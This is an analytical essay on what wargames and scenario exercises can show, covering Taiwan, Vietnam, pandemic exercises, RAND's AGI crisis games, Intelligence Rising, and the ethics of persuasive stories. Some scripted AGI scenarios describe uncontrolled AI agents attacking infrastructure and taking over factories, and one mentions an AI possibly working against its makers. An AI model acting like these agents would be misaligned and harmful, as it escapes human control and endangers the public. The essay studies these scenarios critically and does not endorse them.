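Repetition also can't correct an error that every game shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defenders win 20 games out of 24, or 83 per cent. If the games were independent random trials, that win rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and playing 240 games would reduce it to about 2.4. But suppose every game uses the same figure for the accuracy of American anti-ship missiles, and there is a 30 per cent chance that this figure is much too high. If it is, the defenders would win only 20 per cent of the time. Their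 overall chance of winning is then 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 64 per cent, but another thousand games using the same accuracy figure would still produce a win rate near 83 per cent.

All 24 games also began with an invasion, so they provide no evidence about whether China would invade. It might prefer to blockade the island. CSIS had to run 26 more games to study that option in a separate project, *Lights Out?*, and judged that a blockade would be hard to keep from escalating.

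Published rules let a critic find the missile figure and dispute it. The American military keeps the results of its games about China secret to avoid revealing weaknesses. The Washington Times (2023) reported that, according to analysts and organisers, China often wins these games. That seems to contradict CSIS's results, but the military may have assumed different weapons, asked a different question or made its games especially hard to train its officers. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the rules.

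### Turning games into experiments

Even 24 games is a small sample by scientific standards. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Next-generation wargames* (2018), proposed online games that could attract many players, so that researchers could analyse the results statistically and replicate one another's work. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, who built a platform for such games, argue that they are most useful where real cases are scarce. International crises are too complicated to model easily, and too few have occurred to test the models against.

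In an experimental game, researchers randomly assign groups of players to versions that differ in one respect. Some groups might have a new kind of missile while the others face the same crisis without it. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in how often the two sets of groups escalate is evidence that the missile caused it, at least in the game.

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) lists several questions that policymakers ask, including whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable and whether Russia will use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. An experiment suits the first question fairly well, because researchers can give the weapons to half the groups of players. It suits the second much less well, because a few particular people would make that decision, in circumstances that no random sample of players shares.

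Comparing two versions of a wargame reliably can take many games. Suppose 30 per cent of groups escalate without the missile and 50 per cent escalate with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 93 groups for each version, or 186 games in all. With 12 groups for each, they should expect about four escalations without the missile and six with it, a gap that chance alone would often produce.

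Researchers can find thousands of volunteers online but not thousands of people who have advised a president during a crisis, so a larger sample may mean less relevant players. Reddie (2024) lists biased samples and the influence of umpires and sponsors among the weaknesses of wargames. He adds that researchers are only beginning to understand how a laboratory setting affects the players.

Players also know that nobody will die. Random assignment partly solves this problem. If the lack of real stakes makes every group more aggressive to the same degree, the difference between the two versions of the game could still be informative, even though both rates of escalation are too high. But players with nothing to lose may fire a new missile just to see what it does, and then the lack of stakes would itself produce the difference. RAND's social scientists tried to make their players take their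 choices seriously, which will be difficult for experimenters who want large numbers of quick online games.

### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of political and military games called SIGMA about the growing war in Vietnam. Very senior people took part. The *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* records that McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, agreed to play in the game planned for mid-September 1964.

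*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game held in late summer 1964, probably the same one, judging by its date. Kempster's source was Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who had led a study of whether bombing North Vietnam would make it give up. In the game, North Vietnam responded to American bombing by sending more troops into the South. At the end, the American team was still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam was worse than ever. A few months after the game, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

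The game's obvious weakness was that North Vietnam refused to yield because Earle Wheeler, the American general who played it, did. Strictly speaking, the officials learned what Wheeler would do in Hanoi's place. Air Force general Curtis LeMay, Bundy and defence secretary Robert McNamara criticised the games, partly for giving too little weight to air power and too much to emotion.

These critics could be answered. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the series kept reaching much the same result although the scenarios, rules and players changed. Separate evidence supported that result. According to a Hoover Institution account of a 2024 discussion, RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and concluded that they were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Those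 interviews are better evidence of the enemy's resolve than a general's performance in a Pentagon wargame.

Schneider and Ganz report that the games made John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, less confident in bombing. Ball asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks when a recent wargame had shown them to be ineffective. Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read the results, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara.

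Even a president who had read and believed the game's results might have gone ahead. The study that included the game offered no other strategy that would prevent a communist victory, and officials expected a negotiated settlement to lead to one. At the Hoover discussion, the historian Mark Moyar said the president expected the war to be awful but thought that losing South Vietnam would be far worse, because other Asian countries would fall too. But if bombing would not save South Vietnam, the country would fall anyway, after an awful war. The study offered only a faint hope that bombing might gain time. A game that shows a plan failing is easier to act on if someone has worked out the alternatives in the same detail.

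### Dark Winter and smallpox

On 22 and 23 June 2001, four non-governmental organisations ran a wargame called *Dark Winter* at an air force base near Washington. Former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. In the game, the disease spread over about two weeks to 16,000 people in 25 states and to 15 other countries, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

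The Dark Winter exercise was closer to a tabletop than to a free wargame. Its script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), divides it into three segments, each opening with briefings by people playing officials. The players also received memos, newspaper summaries and video news reports. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff describes the exercise as part of a campaign to convince officials that biological weapons were a serious threat, at a time when the likelihood of an attack was difficult or impossible to assess.

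The 16,000 cases depended on assumptions that the organisers had to make, above all about how many people each patient infects, so they were not a finding in the way that Red's surprise attack was. One patient leads to 27 new cases in the third round of infection if each patient infects 3 others, and to 1,000 if each infects 10.

Other results depended less on that number. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) draws lessons from the exercise, which CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* summarises. In the exercise, the country had too little vaccine, and state and federal authorities quarrelled over who should get it and who could restrict travel. Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma said that he and his fellow governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". Any large outbreak of a contagious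 disease could set off that quarrel, whatever its exact rate of spread.

Sam Nunn, a former senator who had taken part in Dark Winter, told Congress about the exercise a month later. According to Pitt Med, few people were alarmed at first. After the attacks of 11 September and the letters containing anthrax, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. The exercise had given officials a vivid picture of a biological attack, but the anthrax letters and the approaching war with Iraq had also given them reasons to fear one. Dark Winter's effect on the plan therefore cannot be separated from the effects of those events.

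### Crimson Contagion and the coronavirus

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent much of 2019 rehearsing for a pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home. The outbreak was expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article from March 2020 reprinted by Pulse Uganda. The series ended with a four-day exercise in August, in which 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to the imaginary outbreak.

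The deaths were part of the script, so they weren't a discovery. The useful results were about administration and supplies. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that:

- the department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other federal agencies
- it would need more than $10 billion at once to secure vaccines and other supplies
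- American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and imports would not fill the gap
- states did not know which channels to use when they asked Washington for help

Officials could check each of these without knowing when a pandemic would come. HHS later said the imagined flu was very different from the coronavirus. That difference matters for vaccines and drugs, but a shortage of masks or confusion about who is in charge is much the same problem with either virus.

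The government did respond to Crimson Contagion, though not on the scale of the problem. The White House said the exercise had led to an executive order on flu vaccines, and officials briefed Congress in December on the difficulty of replacing medical supplies. HHS completed its report in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. Nobody could have built a mask industry in the five months after the August exercise, so it is a weak example of a warning that leaders had time to act on.

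Earlier warnings are better examples. By 2016 a White House review had listed many faults in the American response to the Ebola epidemic, but few of its recommendations led to action. In January 2017 the outgoing administration took about 30 of Donald Trump's incoming officials through an exercise on a deadly flu. Many appeared to take it seriously. By 2020 almost all the senior people who had taken part had left the government, so it no longer had their experience to draw on.

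### Remembering the games that came true

People tell stories about SIGMA and Crimson Contagion because something similar happened afterwards. Suppose governments and think tanks hold 200 crisis exercises in a decade, and each imagined crisis has a 3 per cent chance of happening within a few years. About six of the exercises will then look prophetic even if their designers had no special insight, and journalists will write about those six. Dark Winter is unusual because it is famous even though no smallpox attack followed.

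The best-known story of this kind is about the Battle of Midway in 1942. As the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) tells it, Japanese officers rehearsed the battle in a wargame and lost several aircraft carriers, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. Japan then lost its carriers in the real battle. Bending the rules for that reason would have been just as wrong if Japan had won, but hardly anyone would remember it.

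A game can also match later events because its players were helping to plan them. According to the Hoover account, the SIGMA games correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. Some of the players were also helping to plan the war, so they may have used dates the government was already considering. At the same event, Jacquelyn Schneider warned against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. It is more informative to check whether what the players wrote down beforehand was new, correct at the time, and something anyone could have acted on.

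Nobody can count the misses properly, because most games are secret and many designers treat their rules as intellectual property. Successes are also missing from the record. If an exercise leads a health ministry to stockpile masks and an outbreak then does little harm, reporters have no disaster to trace back to the exercise. An open archive like Hoover's could help with both gaps if it also collects games about wars and epidemics that never happened.

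## What have wargames about advanced AI told policymakers?

Historians can compare the SIGMA games with the war that followed, but games about advanced AI can't yet be compared with real events because most of them concern machines that nobody has built. So far they have mainly produced lists of what players wanted to know or wished their governments could do. Governments can check some of those items now, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Other results depend more on the people who wrote the games.

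### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND has published the results of a long series of games called "Day After AGI." The name comes from a method its researchers had used to study the spread of nuclear weapons before they applied it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how they ran one imaginary crisis in the Persian Gulf six times in five months, revising it as they went.

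*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AGI version works. Ten to 16 people take part without preparing, usually playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. An expert briefs them on an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what it means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

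A notetaker listens for the issues that decisions depend on, the capabilities that players lack, and the ready-made plans, or "playbooks", that they wish existed. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several games.

The second turn follows the script whatever the players advised in the first, so these exercises can show what advice people would give but not what effect it would have. That makes them tabletop exercises rather than wargames, although RAND calls them games.

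Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. He called the goal "not prediction but preparedness". The number of games is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*. Five of the scenarios follow.

| Scenario | What happens in the script | Games | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
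| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support | 6 | 10–16 per game |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | 4 | 50 in all |
| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese AI shuts American spies out of China's networks, then cyberattacks hit the United States and Taiwan | 6 | 10–16 per game |
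| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while others race to acquire similar weapons | 10 | 119 in all |
| Societal Warfare | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | 7 | 10–16 per game |

Two RAND reports from 2026 combine notes from larger numbers of games. For one, RAND used 26 games from five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, to ask what people would need in a period when technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy might all collapse. The other, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 games about economic disruption. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some games may appear in both reports. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios.

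In nearly every economic game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. That warning is close to the premise of the games. Players also pointed out that income tax receipts would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. This second point is more useful because it identifies a specific weakness in public finances, and a finance ministry's economists can estimate the shortfall without playing a game.

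### Tracing one finding to its source

The first turn of Robot Insurgency begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. American intelligence agencies do not know who carried it out. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have begun taking over factories around the world.

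The report's first takeaway is that the government needs to be able to work out quickly who is behind such an attack. The scriptwriters, the players, and Smith and colleagues, who wrote the report, each contributed to this finding.

| Who contributed | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Scriptwriters | They withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to consider who was responsible |
| Players | They said that different attackers would call for incompatible responses, and suggested investing in faster attribution |
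| Authors | They identified attribution in the notes as an issue on which decisions depended, and listed it first |

The scriptwriters made it almost certain that players would discuss attribution, so the players' reasons are more informative than the fact that they discussed it. Players wanted a forceful response if China had launched the attack, one that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan, but they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. The United States could hardly do both, whatever the details of the attack.

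Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. An official may find these measures more useful than the main finding, because they don't require knowing who was responsible first.

Other findings relied more on the authors' interpretation. Notetakers recorded needs that players stated and needs that a discussion only implied. In two games, for example, players discussed how the public might react, and the authors concluded that the government should track how Americans perceive threats and how they are likely to respond. That may be sensible, but the authors inferred it, and the players might have had other priorities.

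Several players across all four games called for investment in attribution. If only half of similar groups would do so, all four would do it about one time in 16, so this is probably a common reaction to this script among such people. Smith and colleagues propose a better test, which is to rerun the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly. If those players make much the same decisions, faster attribution is worth less than the first groups thought.

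### Do officials know who may act?

Some of the most useful evidence comes from three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

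The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a routine problem. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting the government had made a mistake.

Although the cyberattacks were scripted, the script did not cause the officials' uncertainty about their own rules. If a government has no threshold for declaring this kind of emergency, the exercise revealed a real gap, even if nothing like FlowGPT ever appears.

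Players in American games pointed to similar gaps. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players thought state and local officials might face an attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The report recommends clarifying who has authority to respond to foreign influence campaigns. In all four Robot Insurgency games, players questioned whether the government could shut down robots, vehicles and similar systems on a wide scale.

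An analyst who plays a cabinet secretary for two hours may not know about a plan that the real department already has, so a player's ignorance does not always show a gap in government planning. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in Robot Insurgency, and in one game 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth game, in which all 11 players were current or former officials, is better evidence of real gaps, and so are the European sessions. Even then, someone should ask the department concerned whether it already has a plan before the government pays for a new one.

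Some of the reported findings are about things the players could not observe. According to RAND, players in Societal Warfare concluded that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The players were acting as policymakers, so all they knew about the public's response came from the script. They may be right, but surveys or experiments would be needed to show it.

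*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players in Viral Uplift gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. A script about an escaped virus naturally makes people wish they had detected it sooner. But early warning would also help against a natural epidemic, so an official who doubts that AI will soon design viruses could still accept the recommendation.

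### Why China was a target in one game and a partner in another

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies soon begin losing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks strike American factories, banks and telecommunications, and others hit Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive.

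The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises the six sessions, which RAND ran in 2025. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to exploit their access before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several saw the decision as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

That fear was partly built into the scenario, since the scriptwriters had already decided that China was ahead and that American access was vanishing. The players added a willingness to risk retaliation, even though they complained that they had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do. Their willingness is a useful warning about how such people might reason under pressure, but the game is not evidence that a Chinese breakthrough is likely or would give China a lasting advantage.

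The second turn of Robot Insurgency had nearly the opposite result. Players in all four games said that cooperation with China would be vital, and that it would help to set up a private channel to Beijing in advance. They played the same committee as the players in Cyber Surprise, and both sets of games drew on analysts and former officials. Someone who read only one of the reports could get a mistaken idea of how Washington would treat China in any AI crisis. The players' attitude seems to have depended on whether they blamed China or an AI that threatened both countries, and officials might not know which was responsible in the first days of a real attack.

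Players in Two Moonshots all heard the same story but disagreed about what to do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

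Analysts can use the game to identify the belief that separated the groups, but not to determine which group was right. They can then study that belief directly, for example by asking how quickly a country in second place could catch up.

### What the facilitators of Intelligence Rising learned

In Intelligence Rising, players' decisions have consequences. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing the game before the recent boom in AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

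Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chose what AI research to pursue and could take two policy actions of its own invention. Teams committed to their moves before learning what the others had done, and they could keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decided what happened, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Research led step by step towards "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

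The facilitators reported several recurring patterns:

- Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, which they found difficult.
- Companies emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally.
- Espionage was widespread, and teams often stole AI models or the secrets behind them.
- Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time.
- In a race, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

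The rules encouraged some of this behaviour. The game starts in conditions that resemble a race, and a team with a score for cyber power and the right to move in secret will probably think of spying. The frequent ties may come more from how the designers laid out the stages of research than from how real laboratories compete. Facilitators also decided how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, so the link between cooperation and good outcomes partly reflects their existing beliefs.

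The companies' misleading statements about safety are harder to attribute to the game's rules. Players made them with no salary or share price at stake, which suggests that competition alone can tempt people to neglect safety. Real executives also face lawsuits and objections from their employees, so the game does not show how often they would do the same.

The facilitators concluded that American elections disrupt long-term strategy and that a transfer of power to the right can harm AI policy. This lesson looks especially doubtful because they also observed that even American players were not good at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. It may reflect how players imagine Republicans more than how Republicans govern.

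The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the results. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory. A fourth author, who had not run any games, had each facilitator write down answers separately before discussing them with the others. This was a sensible precaution, although the facilitators had already been sharing their experiences for years.

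Running the games seems to have changed the facilitators' opinions. They became more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. The release of ChatGPT about halfway through those four years may also have contributed to the change.

RAND also has a game about relations between states, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), in which national leaders must develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Such a game needs assumptions about what AGI would do for each country, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Its results are therefore likely to depend on those assumptions more than the results of a two-hour discussion of who may close a port depend on its script.

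The AI Futures Project used its tabletop exercises as material for *AI 2027*. Readers usually cannot tell whether an idea in the plot, such as the AI lie detector, came from players, or how many groups thought of it. The number of exercises alone tells them very little. If the project reported, for example, that 20 of the roughly 25 groups had kept using an AI that might be working against its makers, readers would learn something about how people reason under that pressure.

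### Who plays, who pays and what happens next

People who agree to play a game about advanced AI tend to be interested in AI already. Smith and colleagues invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or might be affected by AGI, people those officials recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such players know more about AI than most people but are also more likely to accept the designers' view of the danger.

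Some players may also have taken part more than once. Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours in the first 52 RAND games. At two hours per game, that is about 700 places, or 13 or 14 per game, but they may have been filled by far fewer than 700 people. Someone who has already played one AI crisis may arrive at the next with the same solution in mind. RAND could check this by publishing how many different people played and comparing newcomers with repeat players.

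Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and economic disruption all recommend that the government get better at assessing AI systems itself. But Gregory Smith co-wrote all three, and the Day After method prompts every group to think about what its government lacks. The report on the European exercises makes the same recommendation, and it had different authors and drew on officials from other countries. This adds some support, although RAND and its method were involved there too.

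Philanthropic gifts partly funded Robot Insurgency. Several donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Funding could still affect which crises researchers study, and readers who hear about many games on rogue AI may think it more likely than other dangers. The economic games and Societal Warfare relied on RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts.

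The biggest gap in the evidence is what happened after the games. Smith and colleagues end with plans for more games and do not report whether any agency acted on the first four. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention an evaluation of how Intelligence Rising affected its players, which was forthcoming when they wrote. A simple follow-up would be to ask the German, Dutch and French governments in a year whether they have set a threshold for an AI emergency. Asking the same question of a few similar governments that held no exercise would help show whether the exercises made a difference.

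### When a language model plays the enemy

Some researchers have begun to replace human players with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the opening scenario, in which a Russian drilling platform was anchored under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game lasted five turns, which represented about 24 hours.

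The designers gave the model a set of weights for Russia's priorities and institutions. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. They also included an "escalation penalty", an average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce a single national decision based on these factors.

When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged video that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public. The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure.

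But the experts also found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, reacted to humiliation, or took the theatrical risks they associate with Vladimir Putin. At one point it proposed an environmental conference that served no obvious Russian aim. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the text such models are trained on. The designers had put nothing about Putin's personality in the instructions, so they had left out much of what the experts found missing.

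No human team played Russia for comparison, so the game cannot show whether the model did better or worse than an expert would have. The game also used ChatGPT 4.0, and the newer models that had already surpassed it might play differently.

A model could play the same crisis thousands of times, but those games would only give a precise picture of how one model responds to one set of instructions. Changing the penalty might change the results more than any difference between Russia and another country would. The model's moves are therefore weak evidence of what people in Moscow would do, though they may suggest possibilities for a human analyst to examine.

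The attachés' reactions are better evidence about people, because the attachés were real officers from the countries concerned. Their disagreement over the staged video suggests where the alliance might divide, though a human opponent could have set them the same problem. The model's moves would be more directly useful to a government considering whether to ask a model for advice in a crisis, because it would need to know how the model behaves.

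## When is it legitimate to persuade people with a story?

Wargame players know that somebody designed the crisis and can argue with the umpire, but someone who reads a scenario alone has nobody to argue with and may not notice how the story is changing her mind. The author may believe the danger is real and also know that a frightening scene will win more support than a table of figures. Whether using the scene is fair depends partly on what makes persuasion manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

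### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a campaigner wants parliament to pay for larger grain reserves. He sends one member the drought story, in which a failed harvest abroad leads to riots and the fall of a government. He also does three things to win her vote:

- He opens with a hungry child in a bread queue, a scene that adds no facts.
- He thinks the whole story has a 26 per cent chance of happening, but keeps quiet about this because he knows that most readers come away with a much higher figure.
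- In a covering letter he points out, truthfully, that most of her party supports the reserves and that she will look heartless if she does not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most theories treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Literally bypassing reason would require something like hypnosis, and the member is thinking the whole time she reads. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The child in the queue may count as manipulation under this definition, because although the member knows that the campaigner wants her vote, she may not know that picturing an event can make it seem likelier, as it did for Carroll's students. Calling every influence that isn't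 rational manipulative seems too broad, because graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

On the trickery account, to manipulate someone is to lead them into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Keeping quiet about the 26 per cent is a clear case of this. The scene with the child is harder to judge, because a famine really would starve children and some pity and fear are appropriate. It is a trick only if it makes the member feel more pity or fear than the risk warrants.

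Pressure is different again. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor would be upset if he refused. He isn't convinced that he should take it, and he could say no, but saying no would be awkward. The campaigner's letter puts much the same pressure on its reader, although nothing in it is hidden or false.

| What the campaigner does | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
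|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a hungry child | Possibly | Only if her fear becomes excessive | No |
| Keeps quiet about the 26 per cent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says she will look heartless | No | Only if it makes her feel undeserved guilt | Yes |

Philosophers who favour the trickery account also disagree about whether an author who is sincerely wrong can manipulate readers. Claudia Mills thinks a manipulator must know that the reasons he offers are bad, but Jason Hanna thinks it is enough that they are bad. If William Le Queux really believed in the 5,000 German spies he wrote about, he manipulated his readers by Hanna's standard but not by Mills's.

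In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential but argues that it fails. He thinks manipulators are negligent, because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reason to agree. By this standard, an author who adds a hungry child to a story only because tests show that it wins votes is manipulating readers, even if those readers end up with accurate beliefs.

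The trickery account is the most practical of these for a scenario writer because it suggests checking whether readers finish with beliefs and fears that the writer thinks are accurate. Pressure is more likely to come from the campaign around a story than from the text.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified, though an honest method would be better if one were available. A writer who believes AI could kill everyone may feel he is in the same position, but the interrogator knows the bomb exists, while the writer is still trying to convince people that the danger is real. If he tricks them, he makes it harder for them to find out if he is wrong.

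The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama may not be wrong at all. Presumably this is because people go to the theatre to be moved. A policy scenario uses some of the same techniques on people who are deciding how to vote or spend public money, so its author can't use that excuse.

### Would the story work as well if it were false?

Even a story without tricks may be a poor way to change minds if it could have persuaded people of a falsehood just as well. Scott Alexander argued this in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), eight years before AI 2027, which he helped make more engaging. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work equally well for good and bad causes. Martin Luther King and Hitler, for example, both made persuasive emotional appeals. He thought logical debate was an asymmetric weapon because,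 when done properly, it can only prove things that are true. Without such weapons, he wrote, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence" (quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*).

This idea can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a gripping story convinces 60 per cent of its readers of its central claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. The ratio is 1, so a reader learns nothing about the claim's truth from being convinced. If careful debate convinces 60 per cent of people when a claim is true and only 20 per cent when it is false, the ratio is 3. Someone who began with even odds and knows only that the debate convinced her should now give the claim a 75 per cent chance of being true.

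Stories could even favour the wrong side. The writer Davis Kingsley has warned that some tactics work better for bad causes than for good ones. Krause and Rucker's advertising experiments fit that worry, because a story was more persuasive than a list of facts only when the facts were weak.

But Alexander was comparing stories with debate in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he doubted that such debate ever occurs. His essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) questions whether reasoned debate always favours the truth. A story can also pass on a conclusion that its author reached by better means, and its reliability then depends on those means. A scenario forecast with dates is less symmetric than most fiction because events will eventually count against a false one, though it may already have persuaded people by then.

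This disagreement surfaced in an online exchange about titotal's critique of AI 2027. Some people had complained that titotal was trying to lower the project's standing. One commenter replied that anyone who objects to seeking status at the expense of good discussion should also object to AI 2027, because of its storytelling and publicity campaign. He was asking for consistent standards, not condemning either side. A defender of AI 2027 answered that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on drafts of the scenario before the publicity began.

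The critic then guessed at why they disagreed. He saw gripping storytelling as a symmetric weapon "to be regarded with suspicion by default", and thought the defender saw it as a valuable way to get people to engage with a topic. The defender had not put it that way, but he did say that he most wanted people to argue against the scenario.

Later events gave each of them some support. A member of the AI 2027 team said that almost none of the people who saw drafts had looked at the timelines forecast, and that nobody had raised titotal's objections. Publishing the story therefore brought scrutiny that the private reviews had not. But probably only a small fraction of the website's visitors read a long critique of the code. A story can thus improve the debate among specialists even if most of its readers never see that debate.

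### Fiction treated as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to what people do with a story afterwards. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he recalls that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treated the films like history, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too, even though they did not believe the films would come true.

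Yudkowsky gives two reasons why fiction cannot serve as that kind of evidence. The first is that storytellers choose events that are fun to watch. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. The second is that even a careful storyteller cannot write "I don't know". Yudkowsky describes a hero whose weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus. Nobody could follow such a story for long, so an author has to pick one weapon.

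A familiar story also determines where discussion begins. An enormous number of futures are possible, and most of the work of forecasting is finding reasons to take a few of them seriously. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* has skipped that work, and will probably go on to ask who would win a war between people and robots rather than whether there would be a war at all.

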